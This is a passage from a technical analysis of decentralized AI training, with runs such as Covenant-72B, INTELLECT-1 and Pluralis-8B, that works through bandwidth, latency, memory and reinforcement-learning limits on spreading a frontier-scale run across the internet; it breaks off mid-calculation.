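Some of the saving probably came from progress shared across the field. The Covenant team used a model design in the style of Meta's Llama 3, Google's method of splitting text into tokens, and a public collection of filtered web text. None of these existed when Meta trained LLaMA-2. Developers who start later can get more from each FLOP because others have already found out what works. This helps decentralized projects keep up with older company models, but it helps them less in catching up with the newest ones,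 whose developers use the same public research and add their own.

Capability also depends on what happens after pretraining. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing despite its size. OpenAI got more out of GPT-5 through further training, especially the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. Comparing two models' total compute can therefore be a poor way to judge how far apart their capabilities are, particularly when one developer has put far more work into the later stages of training.

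Covenant-72B had very little of this later training. After the decentralized run, the team tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens of example conversations and deliberately left out examples that showed step-by-step reasoning. The pretrained model could handle only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, and the tuning extended this to about 8,000 tokens. Short multiple-choice questions don't reveal the 8,000-token limit, but it would rule out many of the long programming and research tasks that people now give to frontier models.

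A future project could improve on both points without a much larger pretraining run. Reinforcement learning is also the easiest part of training to spread over the internet, as INTELLECT-2 showed. Decentralized models could therefore become considerably more capable even if the gap in compute does not narrow.

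## Testing whether internet links are fast enough

A project with enough chips for a frontier run could still fail if the chips spent most of their time waiting for one another's updates. A simple division gives the length of the wait:

synchronization time = data exchanged ÷ bandwidth

The slowdown depends on how long chips wait for each exchange compared with how long they compute between exchanges. If they compute for 20 minutes and then wait for 20, they train only half the time, and the project needs twice as many chips to finish on schedule. If they wait for only one minute, the project loses about 5% of their time.

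Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years for training DeepSeek v3 over home connections comes from this division. Each update uses 32 bits per parameter, and the calculation doubles the total because every node both sends and receives:

671 billion × 32 bits × 2 ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Repeating that wait for each of the run's 235,000 steps gives the 5,000 years. To finish in 100 days, each step could last only 37 seconds. The exchange would have to be about 20,000 times faster to fit into that time, and about 400,000 times faster to take up only 5% of it. Epoch AI calculates that with the same home connection and no compression, the largest model that nodes could synchronize within ten minutes would have about 600 million parameters.

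### What each Covenant-72B participant sent

Covenant-72B's participants synchronized every 30 steps and sent only a small part of each update. The software divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 14 bits, with 12 to identify its position among the 4,096 and 2 for its rounded value.

Full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

Compressed block: 64 × 14 bits = 896 bits

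The compressed block is 146 times smaller. An update for all 72 billion parameters is therefore about 15.8 billion bits, or 2 GB, instead of 288 GB. Synchronizing every 30 steps rather than every step brings the total reduction in data sent to about 4,400-fold. INTELLECT-1 synchronized every 100 steps and used 8 bits per number, which gives a 400-fold reduction.

The messages could be somewhat smaller still. In theory, about 7.4 bits are enough to record each position, but *Covenant-72B* reports that a code close to that limit added too much overhead.

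Each round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so participants were computing 94.5% of the time. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, similarly put the communication overhead at 6%. *Covenant-72B* calculates that INTELLECT-1 spent 82.1% of its time computing, based on 38 minutes of computing and an average of 8.3 minutes of synchronization.

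These percentages count only the time lost to communication, but chips also fall short of their maximum speed for other reasons. INTELLECT-1's chips achieved 43.3% of their maximum even with no communication between nodes, and 36.0% when the nodes were spread around the world.

Synchronizing INTELLECT-1's nodes took much longer when they were farther apart. Jaghouar and colleagues report that a typical synchronization took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were in Asia as well. The nodes passed data around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole ring. Some links suddenly slowed down for no apparent reason, so the team measured the links continuously and rearranged the ring to avoid the worst ones.

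Prime Intellect later wrote its own software for such exchanges and tested it on 18 Google Cloud machines in North America and Europe, using one of Google's faster network services. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025) reports that exchanging 1.07 GB took 90.5 seconds. That works out to about 180 megabits per second (Mb/s) in each direction for each machine, limited by the link under the Atlantic.

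### Why the 70 seconds do not fit the stated bandwidth

According to *Covenant-72B*, the 70-second figure assumes that no node exceeds 500 Mb/s for downloads or 110 Mb/s for uploads. Those speeds are too low. Uploading one 15.8-gigabit update at 110 Mb/s takes 143 seconds, already twice the reported total. Each participant also had to download the updates of up to 19 others:

19 × 15.8 gigabits ÷ 0.5 gigabits per second ≈ 600 seconds, or 10 minutes

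The limits may apply to each chip. A node had eight chips, so its download limit would be 4 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and the downloads would take about 75 seconds. However, *Covenant-72B* gives the limits per node, and so does *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, which describes the 70 seconds as an average from test measurements on a 70-billion-parameter model. Another possibility is that someone wrote "megabits" but meant "megabytes", which would also make the true speeds eight times higher. The published descriptions do not show which explanation is right, if either is.

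The bandwidth figure is more likely to be wrong than the 70 seconds. *Checkpoint-One* reports a similar overhead from the run itself. An earlier test on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 15 participants and the same compression, shows the same kind of mismatch. Its downloads would have taken about 49 seconds at 500 Mb/s, but the reported time for all communication was 12 seconds.

Covenant-72B's participants therefore probably had download speeds of about 4 Gb/s. That is plausible for servers in data centers, since INTELLECT-1's links ranged from 500 Mb/s to 4 Gb/s. A participant with the stated speeds would have waited more than 12 minutes per round and computed only about 62% of the time. The 94.5% figure is good evidence about well-connected servers, but it doesn't show that ordinary broadband is fast enough.

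Covenant-72B compressed its updates 146-fold, but this reduced the download per exchange by a factor of less than four compared with INTELLECT-1's method. In INTELLECT-1's ring, each node received about 19 GB per synchronization, however many nodes took part. The same method would have needed about 137 GB for a model of Covenant's size. Each Covenant participant received about 37 GB, because everyone downloaded everyone else's update. Much of the improvement in waiting time must therefore have come from moving data faster. Covenant used cloud storage from Cloudflare, which copies files to servers around the world, so each participant could download from a fast server rather than from the slowest member of a ring.

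### How traffic grows with participants and model size

Covenant's method suited 20 participants, but the volume of downloads rises with every participant who joins and in proportion to the size of the model. The table applies Covenant's compression to larger runs.

| Participants | Parameters | Size of one update | Download per participant per round | Time at 500 Mb/s | Time at 4 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
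| 20 | 72 billion | 2 GB | 37 GB | 10 minutes | 75 seconds |
| 1,000 | 72 billion | 2 GB | 2 TB | 9 hours | 66 minutes |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 27 GB | 520 GB | 2.3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 27 GB | 27 TB | 5 days | 15 hours |

To download 27 TB in one minute, a participant would need a connection of about 3.6 terabits per second (Tb/s). That is slightly faster than the 3.2 Tb/s that Jaghouar and colleagues give for links between servers in a data center, so the project would lose the advantage of using the internet.

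A project can keep downloads from growing with the number of participants by having one service add up the updates and send back only the total. The total is harder to compress than a single update because participants choose different parameters to report, and with 1,000 participants, nearly every parameter may appear in at least one update. Even so, a full update for a 72-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per number is 72 GB, far less than 2 TB. The project then depends on whoever runs the service, which gives the operator the kind of control that Pluralis kept over its own run.

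Researchers are also trying to do without a central service. *SPICE* (2026) uses "gossip", in which machines exchange parameters directly with one another and changes spread through the network. Each exchange includes only some of the parameters. In tests with artificially limited bandwidth, SPICE trained faster than the alternatives at every speed tried. But the tests used eight graphics cards in a single machine and models of at most 551 million parameters, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform on a network of thousands of machines.

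Larger models make the problem worse when the training deadline is fixed. If the chips and the text per round stay the same, doubling the model's size doubles both the computing time and the synchronization time, so their ratio stays the same. But developers usually train larger models on proportionally more text, so a model twice the size needs about four times the total computation. To finish on time, the project must use about four times the computing power, which shortens each round of computing.

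Epoch AI estimates that when a model grows by a factor of n, the computing time between exchanges falls by a factor of n^0.7, while the synchronization time rises by a factor of n. This estimate allows for somewhat larger batches as models grow.

Epoch AI uses INTELLECT-1 to show how much larger decentralized training runs could get. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each instead of 8, would cut traffic eightfold and allow a model eight times larger, which takes about 64 times the compute to train. Letting chips keep computing while data travels would allow the model's size to double on top of that, which takes another four times the compute. Together, these changes would support a run with about 250 times the compute of INTELLECT-1.

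That product is too optimistic under Epoch AI's own scaling estimate. Making the model eight times larger would shorten the computing time from 38 minutes to about 9, only slightly longer than the 7 minutes of communication it has to cover. Together, the two measures allow a model about nine times larger and a run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 1/200 of frontier scale. Epoch AI's general conclusion that bandwidth is unlikely to limit decentralized training soon therefore depends on stronger compression or faster links than those in this example.

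Overlapping computation with communication works in small tests. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* describes eight workers training a 1-billion-parameter model and synchronizing a third of it at a time. This cut peak traffic to a third with almost no change in the model's final error, but total traffic stayed the same.

Training a mixture-of-experts model requires nodes to exchange more data than training a dense model with the same amount of computing. Each token uses only some of the parameters, but over a whole round the nodes change nearly all of them and have to exchange those changes.

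### Whether internet links are catching up

Links inside data centers have been getting faster too. SF Compute, which sells time on AI clusters, specifies at least 400 Gb/s per chip for clusters of H100s, H200s and B200s, and 800 Gb/s for the newer B300s. Nvidia lists the same 800 Gb/s for connections between racks of its GB300 systems. Moving to B300s therefore doubled the bandwidth of an eight-chip server from 3.2 to 6.4 Tb/s.

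INTELLECT-1's internet links in 2024 were 800 to 6,400 times slower than 3.2 Tb/s. Covenant's participants in 2025 and 2026 probably had about 4 Gb/s, the top of INTELLECT-1's range. The gap doesn't appear to be narrowing, though two runs are too few to establish a trend. Internet speeds would have to double to keep pace with the move to B300s.

Home connections are slower still. Under Covenant's method, uploading one update would take about four and a half minutes at 60 Mb/s, the speed Epoch AI gave as typical in December 2025. Downloading the other 19 updates would take longer, 25 minutes at the 200 Mb/s minimum that Pluralis required.

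Long-distance fiber has much higher capacity than these figures. A single fiber pair can carry about 51 Tb/s with current equipment, and MAREA, a transatlantic cable, carries 200 Tb/s. The bottleneck is usually the connection a participant rents or the route its traffic takes.

Chips have also become faster relative to their links. A B200 does more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, but SF Compute specifies the same 400 Gb/s link for both. A faster chip finishes its share of the work sooner and needs to exchange data more often, which makes slow links a bigger handicap. Most of the progress so far has come from methods that send less data.

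### Why latency matters less than bandwidth

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer through glass fiber. A message to the opposite side of the world, 20,000 kilometers away, therefore takes at least 0.1 seconds, and the reply takes just as long. Real routes take longer. Laying more fiber increases bandwidth but doesn't reduce this minimum delay.

This delay hardly mattered for Covenant-72B, because a round trip of 0.2 seconds is about one six-thousandth of a 20-minute training round. Even adding 0.2 seconds to each of DeepSeek v3's 235,000 steps would have lengthened its run by only 13 hours. An exchange that needs many messages in sequence can take longer than one round trip, but the delay is still small when exchanges are 20 minutes apart.

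Latency becomes a serious obstacle when machines have to exchange data many times within a step. In a data center, engineers often divide the multiplications inside each layer of a model among several chips, which then have to combine their results before the next layer can start. A model with 120 layers might need 480 such exchanges per step. At 9 microseconds each, they take about 4 thousandths of a second. At 0.1 seconds each, they would take 48 seconds. For this reason, decentralized projects keep that kind of division inside a single node. (Some also split the model by layers across the internet, which needs fewer exchanges but has its own limits.)

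### What dedicated fiber makes possible

A company that lays its own cables is in a different position. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 50 times today's frontier scale, in about 100 days.

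The design uses ordinary training, which synchronizes fully after every step. Its hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run would take about 1.8 million steps, and each could last about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed 5% of that, or roughly a quarter of a second, for synchronization.

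Each link would carry 6 petabits per second (6,000 Tb/s), or 30 times the capacity of MAREA. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the update takes:

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6,000 trillion bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The 4,800 kilometers of fiber add 0.024 seconds, for a total of about 0.22 seconds. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, even without counting the chips. By comparison, a 10 Gb/s business internet connection could send an update in one second only for a model of up to about 560 million parameters.

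Companies have already taken smaller steps toward decentralized training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough power, because linked sites are more complicated to build and run.

The 10-gigawatt design is strong evidence that distance alone does not prevent frontier training. It is not evidence that volunteer swarms or pooled rented clusters could do the same, because it depends on a single developer that can pay for private cables between all its sites.

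### The limits inside a single cluster

Moving data is also a constraint inside data centers. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how large a three-month training run could become before chips spent too much time waiting for data. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, efficiency starts to fall sharply at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

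Total computation grows with the square of the model's size, but the work in each batch grows much more slowly. Finishing on time therefore requires more chips, and each does a smaller part of every multiplication. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows takes about 2d³ operations, but the chip reads or writes only about 3d² numbers. As each chip's part shrinks, its arithmetic falls faster than its data movement, until it spends most of its time waiting for data.

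Developers could go beyond this point by buying more chips and using them less efficiently. Latency sets a harder limit, at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. If a model has N parameters and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute well, it needs 20N ÷ B steps, where B is the number of tokens per batch. Each step has to pass through every layer forward and backward, with two multiplications in each direction, so it takes at least four times the number of layers times the latency of one multiplication. This gives:

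N ≤ (training time × B) ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

For a three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. With an internet delay of 0.1 seconds instead, the same formula gives a limit of about 33 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP, which is less compute than Covenant-72B used. Decentralized training therefore gains a lot by keeping these frequent exchanges inside a node.

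Both limits depend heavily on batch size, because larger batches mean fewer steps. When Epoch AI used another study's finding that batches can grow faster with the amount of training text, the point where efficiency falls moved from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. DeepSeek v3 already used batches of 63 million tokens. The 10-gigawatt design assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which helps explain how it can go beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

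At fivefold growth per year, the frontier would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a little under two years. If large batches work badly, the leading companies could slow down at that point, which would help anyone trying to catch up. But a decentralized project can't count on this, since the companies have good reason to find better methods and can also use those that decentralized projects have developed.

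### Whether the links could carry a frontier run

Skeptics argue that training needs constant communication and that internet links are far too slow for it. *The Real Limits of Distributed LLM Training* (2026) analyzes a design for training across thousands of consumer graphics cards and lists bandwidth as one of seven ways it fails. It concludes that a centralized cluster is faster, cheaper and safer for frontier models.

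*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), a post on Pluralis's website, accepts that the usual training methods would be extremely slow over the internet. It gives speeds of about 200 Mb/s for the internet and about 500 Gb/s for a data center. But it argues that engineers designed those methods for data centers, and that other methods can work with much less communication. Its main example is a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which researchers trained over 200 Mb/s links at about half the normal speed.

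Covenant-72B has since shown that Long's general point was right, at least for well-connected servers. Whether the reply holds at frontier scale depends on the amount of data. Training a model with 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens would take 10^27 FLOP. If the best batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens, as Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design assumes, batches could be about 190 million tokens, and the run would take about 310,000 steps. Finishing in 100 days would allow 28 seconds per step, or about 14 minutes for 30 steps.

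With Covenant's compression, each update would be 79 GB. If 20 large clusters took part, each would download about 1.5 TB per round.

| Download speed of each cluster | Wait per round | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Mb/s | 6.7 hours | 3% |
| 4 Gb/s | 50 minutes | 22% |
| 10 Gb/s | 20 minutes | 41% |
| 100 Gb/s | 2 minutes | 88% |

The speeds that worked for Covenant-72B would be far too slow, but 100 Gb/s would be enough. That is only a quarter of the speed SF Compute specifies for linking a single H100 to the rest of its cluster. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every 30 would raise the figure for 10 Gb/s to about 70%, but it can also reduce how much the model learns. Nobody has tested this compression on a model anywhere near this size, and a mixture-of-experts model would need more bandwidth.

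At the speed Covenant's chips achieved, each of the 20 clusters would need about 11,500 B200s. Each would draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for satellites to find it. To stay hidden, a project would have to divide the work among many more sites. With 1,000 participants with about 230 chips each, every participant would need nearly two hours per round to download everyone's updates, even at 100 Gb/s. A service that combined the updates could cut this to about four minutes, but it would have to send out 2.9 petabytes per round, and every participant would still need a 100 Gb/s connection.

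Smaller participants need links as fast as larger ones do, because the amount each participant downloads depends on the size of the model, not on how many chips it contributes. A fast connection is a minor expense for a cluster of 11,500 chips but a major one for a single server.

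## Testing whether a frontier-size model fits on the machines

Small participants also run short of memory. Training a model typically takes about eight times as much memory as storing it, so a machine that can run a finished model may be unable to train it.

### What training keeps in memory

In a common setup, each parameter takes 16 bytes of memory. The parameter itself takes 2 bytes, and its gradient takes 2 more. The optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, uses the other 12. The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate the parameter's updates. It also keeps a more precise copy of the parameter, because many updates are so small that rounding to 2 bytes would erase them. The two averages and the copy take 4 bytes each.

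The table leaves out activations, which also take up memory. These are the intermediate results of each layer, which a chip uses to compute gradients, and their size depends on how much text the chip handles at once. Engineers can save memory by storing only each layer's input and recomputing the rest later. Pluralis-8B has 32 layers and represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so these inputs would take about 1.3 GB for a passage of 4,096 tokens.

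| | 8 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16 GB | 144 GB | 2 TB |
| Gradients | 16 GB | 144 GB | 2 TB |
| Optimizer state | 96 GB | 864 GB | 12 TB |
| Total | 128 GB | 1.15 TB | 16 TB |
| Gaming cards needed (24 GB each) | 6 | 48 | 667 |
| Servers needed (8 B200s, about 1.5 TB) | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Racks needed (72 GB300 chips, about 20 TB) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

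This arithmetic probably explains why Covenant-72B called for eight B200s per participant. Eight H100s have 640 GB, little more than half the memory needed to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

### Why full copies exclude small participants

DiLoCo-style methods need a full copy of the model on every node, so the node with the least memory limits the model's size. A project with small nodes must either turn them away or choose a smaller model.

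A model with 2.9 trillion parameters, the size that suits a frontier-scale run, would take about 46 TB of memory, or the capacity of about 240 B200s. Even in a project with 1,000 participants who each had 230 chips, each participant would have slightly too little memory to hold the model.

Choosing a smaller model wastes compute. A server with eight B200s can hold a full copy of a model with about 90 billion parameters. Using 10^27 FLOP to train a model that small would take about 1,850 trillion tokens, 32 times as many as the larger model needs. That much useful text probably doesn't exist, and a small model learns less and less from each additional token.

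Participants can fit a larger model by moving the optimizer state to ordinary system memory, as Pluralis did. Only 4 of the 16 bytes per parameter then stay on the chip, so the model can be up to four times larger. Moving the weights off the chip as well makes training slow. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) tested this with layers as large as those of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each batch took 273 minutes, compared with 168 minutes when the layers were divided among several machines.

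### How Agora divided Pluralis-8B

The main alternative to full copies is pipeline parallelism, which divides the model by layers. Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, split the model into seven stages, with six layers each in the first and last stages and four in each of the others. Several machines, called workers, held copies of the same stage.

Separate programs called trainers moved the text through the stages. A trainer holds no part of the model and needs no graphics card. According to Avraham and colleagues, each passage went through the following steps:

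1. The trainer sends the passage to a worker in the first stage, which runs its layers and returns the activations.
2. The trainer forwards them to a worker in the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the error.
3. The trainer then goes back through the same workers in reverse order. Each one recomputes its activations, works out the gradients for its own parameters and returns the signal that the previous stage needs.
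4. Once a stage's workers have together processed 2,048 passages, each updates its own copy. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their parameters in the background, so a full pass over the parameters takes 400 steps.

The uncompressed activations for one passage would come to 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 Mb/s. A worker in the middle stages typically needed only about 0.3 seconds to process them. Pluralis shortened the sending time by changing the model. Each layer adds its results to the 5,120 numbers that describe a token. Pluralis built the layers so that everything they add is a mixture of about 51 fixed patterns (a small subspace, in mathematical terms). A worker therefore sends only the amount of each pattern, which cuts the traffic about a hundredfold. The receiver has the same patterns and uses them to rebuild all 5,120 numbers exactly.

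The transfer loses no information, but the restriction leaves the model with fewer trainable parameters. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion, while the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues found no harm in tests on models with about 1 billion parameters, but they had no full-size unrestricted model for comparison.

Agora's trainers give faster workers more passages. If a worker stops responding, the trainers avoid it for a while and use another from the same stage. A replacement worker downloads a saved copy of its stage, which is already out of date. Before it becomes useful, it must also spend 400 steps absorbing the other workers' averages and 100 more preparing its optimizer. At about 50 seconds per step, those 500 steps take roughly seven hours.

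### Why wider models suit slow links better

Supporters argue that models get easier to divide among machines as they grow, because of what Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. As with data movement inside a cluster, computation grows with the cube of the size of the tables being multiplied, while the data to be sent grows only with the square. In a language model, doubling the width (the number of values that describe each token) doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation in each layer, so the chip spends more time computing for each second it spends sending data.

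They tested this with one layer per machine and 500 Mb/s links. The table shows how much of the time the chips were busy.

| Model width | No added delay | 100 ms round trip | 200 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 18% | 3% | 2% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% | 10% |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 82% | 60% | 49% |

The effect is large, but these were V100s, which date from 2017. A B200 is nearly 20 times faster and would finish each layer much sooner, leaving less time to send the results. The same paper has evidence of this from tests with ordinary layers, in which a network of slow T4 chips reached 46% of the speed it would have had with perfect links, and a network of faster A100s 32%.

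### A trillion parameters on gaming cards

A trillion-parameter model makes a good test. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about an eighth of frontier scale. Many leading models may be no larger, since Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

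Suppose a 24 GB card keeps 8 GB free for activations and moves its optimizer state to system memory. It then has room for about 4 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 250 stages. The 4 billion figure is generous, since the middle stages of Pluralis-8B had only about 0.9 billion parameters each. At that size, the trillion-parameter model would need about 1,100 stages.

Long proposed reaching a trillion parameters "simply by making the models very deep". If each layer were the size of one in Llama 3 70B, about 2 GB, the model would have 1,000 layers. Each layer would fit on a card, but the layers would be no wider than today's, so the square-cube law would not help. A more conventional design might have 128 layers with a width of 25,600. Each layer's weights and gradients would take 31 GB, too much for one card. Gaming cards therefore can't take full advantage of the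 law, because the layers that would benefit most are too big to fit on them.

The number of stages also affects how long each passage takes. During a stable stretch, Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens, or 41 passages, per second and had about 745 passages in progress at once. Dividing 745 by 41 gives about 18 seconds for a passage to go through all seven stages and back. Latency accounts for only about 0.4 seconds of this, based on 14 round trips at the contributors' median delay of 28 milliseconds. The rest was spent computing, sending data and waiting in line.

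At the same pace per stage, a passage would need about 11 minutes to get through 250 stages and back. If batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training text, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the run would have about 180,000 steps. Finishing in 100 days would allow 48 seconds per step. If each update had to wait for every passage to finish, the run would take more than three and a half years.

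The project could instead keep updating while passages are in progress, but each passage would then return gradients based on parameters about 13 steps old. Long acknowledges that changing the parameters between the forward and backward passes can make training unstable, and cites early research that found ways to limit this instability. Larger batches would also help, but they would have to be about 13 times the current size.

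Departures would become a serious problem too. Pluralis-8B had about 60 places for outside contributors and 607 departures in roughly five weeks, so a contributor stayed about three and a half days on average. With seven stages, only about one passage in several thousand would lose a worker between its forward and backward passes. With 250 stages, the share would rise to about a quarter, because each passage would involve more workers and take longer. Agora can easily redirect a forward pass, but the backward pass must use the same worker, because the copies in a stage differ slightly. Another worker's gradients would not quite match, and Avraham and colleagues found that this mismatch slows learning.

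Ryabinin and colleagues simulated departures with 4 to 32 stages and found that performance fell as stages were added, even when workers could move to stages that had lost too many. Training runs only as fast as the slowest stage, and adding stages makes it more likely that one is short of workers. At the average speed of the nodes in Pluralis-8B, finishing in 100 days would take about 640 workers per stage. Having that many would even out much of the variation between stages, but it would also make drift harder to limit. Pluralis had around 15 workers in each middle stage and, because of drift, stopped at 16 in the last one even though it was the bottleneck.

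### A trillion parameters on servers

Servers make this much easier. If each has eight B200s and keeps a fifth of its memory for activations, the model needs only about 13 stages. At Agora's pace, a passage would travel through them and back in about half a minute, within the 48-second step. With Agora's hundredfold compression, each server would receive a little over 200 Mb/s of activations and related signals, which a data-center connection can easily handle.

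Each stage would have about 77 billion parameters, so the project would resemble 13 Covenant-72B runs side by side, each training one slice of a larger model. But at the speed Covenant's participants achieved, each stage would need about 270 servers to finish in 100 days, while Covenant-72B combined the work of at most 20. Under Covenant's method, every server would have to download more than 500 GB per round, so the project would need a service to combine the updates or a better way of exchanging them.

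Nobody has trained a model this large this way, and the compression may not work at that size. It worked with 40 patterns at a width of 2,048 and about 51 at a width of 5,120, which is encouraging, but Avraham and colleagues decline to infer a trend from two models. Still, memory does not rule out a trillion-parameter run on pooled servers. That weakens one of Barnett's proposed countermeasures, a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters. A cap that keeps a small site from holding a whole frontier model would have to be much lower to keep it from holding a thirteenth of one.

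### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models need more memory than conventional models that do the same amount of computing, because training must store even the parameters that a token does not use. DeepSeek v3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 10.7 TB of memory, while a conventional model with 37 billion parameters would take 0.6 TB.

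The experts are separate parts of the model, so a project can place them on different nodes. Epoch AI mentions two methods that do this, learning@home and SPES. But tokens may need different experts at every layer, which can require many more transfers between nodes than passing activations from one stage to the next. Even inside its own data center, DeepSeek limited how many machines each token could be sent to, because the links between chips were too slow.

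### Whether reinforcement learning changes the picture

Reinforcement learning seems to avoid much of this, since most of the work is running the model rather than training it. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside machines produced 4,096 answers per step to mathematics and programming problems, while Prime Intellect kept the training on a trusted central cluster. Generating the answers took 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training on them.

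Slow links did little harm because the machines could keep working with an old version of the model. Sending them the 62 GB of new weights took 14 minutes on average, and the central cluster meanwhile trained on answers it already had. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using versions up to four steps old did not reduce learning.

INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that its training method can run than that the method improves a model. The project started with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and improved it only slightly. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, but its instruction-following score fell from 83.4% to 81.5%.

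Jaghouar and colleagues correctly argue that the shift toward generation eases the memory problem, since a machine that only runs a model doesn't need to store gradients or optimizer state. But it must still hold all the weights. INTELLECT-2's weights take up 62 GB and would need three 24 GB gaming cards. A trillion-parameter model's weights would take up 2 TB, more than a server with eight B200s can hold unless the project stores them at lower precision. Sending 2 TB at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved would take seven and a half hours, about as long as 20 INTELLECT-2 steps.

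The team suggests splitting the model across consumer cards for generation too. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need at least 21 cards, and every new token would have to pass through all of them. With a one-way delay of 14 milliseconds between cards, transmission would add about 49 minutes to a 10,000-token answer. This is slow but possible, since the cards could work on other answers in the meantime.

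How much this helps depends on the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Compute for the later stages then grew quickly. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o.

The leading companies do not routinely publish how they currently split compute between training stages, so the 2026 evidence comes from other sources. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives the most detailed figure, reporting that reinforcement learning used about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the compute, in one complete development process. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports a higher share. It cites a disclosure by the programming-software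 company Cursor that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pretraining the underlying model. The article concludes that this is now true of frontier companies generally, but one programming model is weak evidence for that.

If generation takes four-fifths of the compute for reinforcement learning, a 17% share means that about 14% of the total can easily tolerate slow links. Even at a 50% share, the figure is only 40%. (The share of chip time would be higher, because Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5–20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining.)

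Pretraining is also still worthwhile. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites OpenAI measurements showing that the company's newer pretrained models keep getting better at predicting unfamiliar code. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew. For larger models, however, more pretraining sometimes helped more than more reinforcement learning. The later training stages also require increasing resources, and Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares their demands to those of pretraining in early 2023.

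A decentralized project can skip pretraining by starting from a model that someone else has released, as INTELLECT-2 did. The project then depends on a company releasing a model close to the frontier and on participants having enough memory to run it.

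## Estimating how much compute is lost by spreading a run

A decentralized run of 10^27 FLOP would probably produce a worse model than a run of the same size in one data center. Copies of a model that train apart tend to learn less from the same amount of computation. Their chips also spend time waiting, and even while working they run well below their maximum speed. Multiplying the three effects gives the share of the hardware's maximum that becomes useful computation:

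useful share = utilization × time not spent waiting × learning kept

Utilization here covers only the time when the chips are computing. Learning kept is the compute a single cluster would need to reach a given result, divided by the compute the spread-out run needs to reach it. A run that needs 1.5 times as much compute as a cluster therefore keeps 67% of the learning.

INTELLECT-1 provides a check on the first two factors. Its chips reached 43.3% utilization without communication and spent 82.1% of the time computing. Multiplying these gives 35.5%, close to the 36.0% the team measured. Many teams publish only an overall speed, which already includes the time spent waiting, so subtracting that time again would count it twice.

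### What Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B got from their chips

Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion FLOP that its machines could have performed at full speed. That is 63% of the efficiency of their baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model training on a cluster of H100s. Each token took about 6 × 8.6 billion = 51.6 billion FLOP, so the combined figure for utilization and waiting is:

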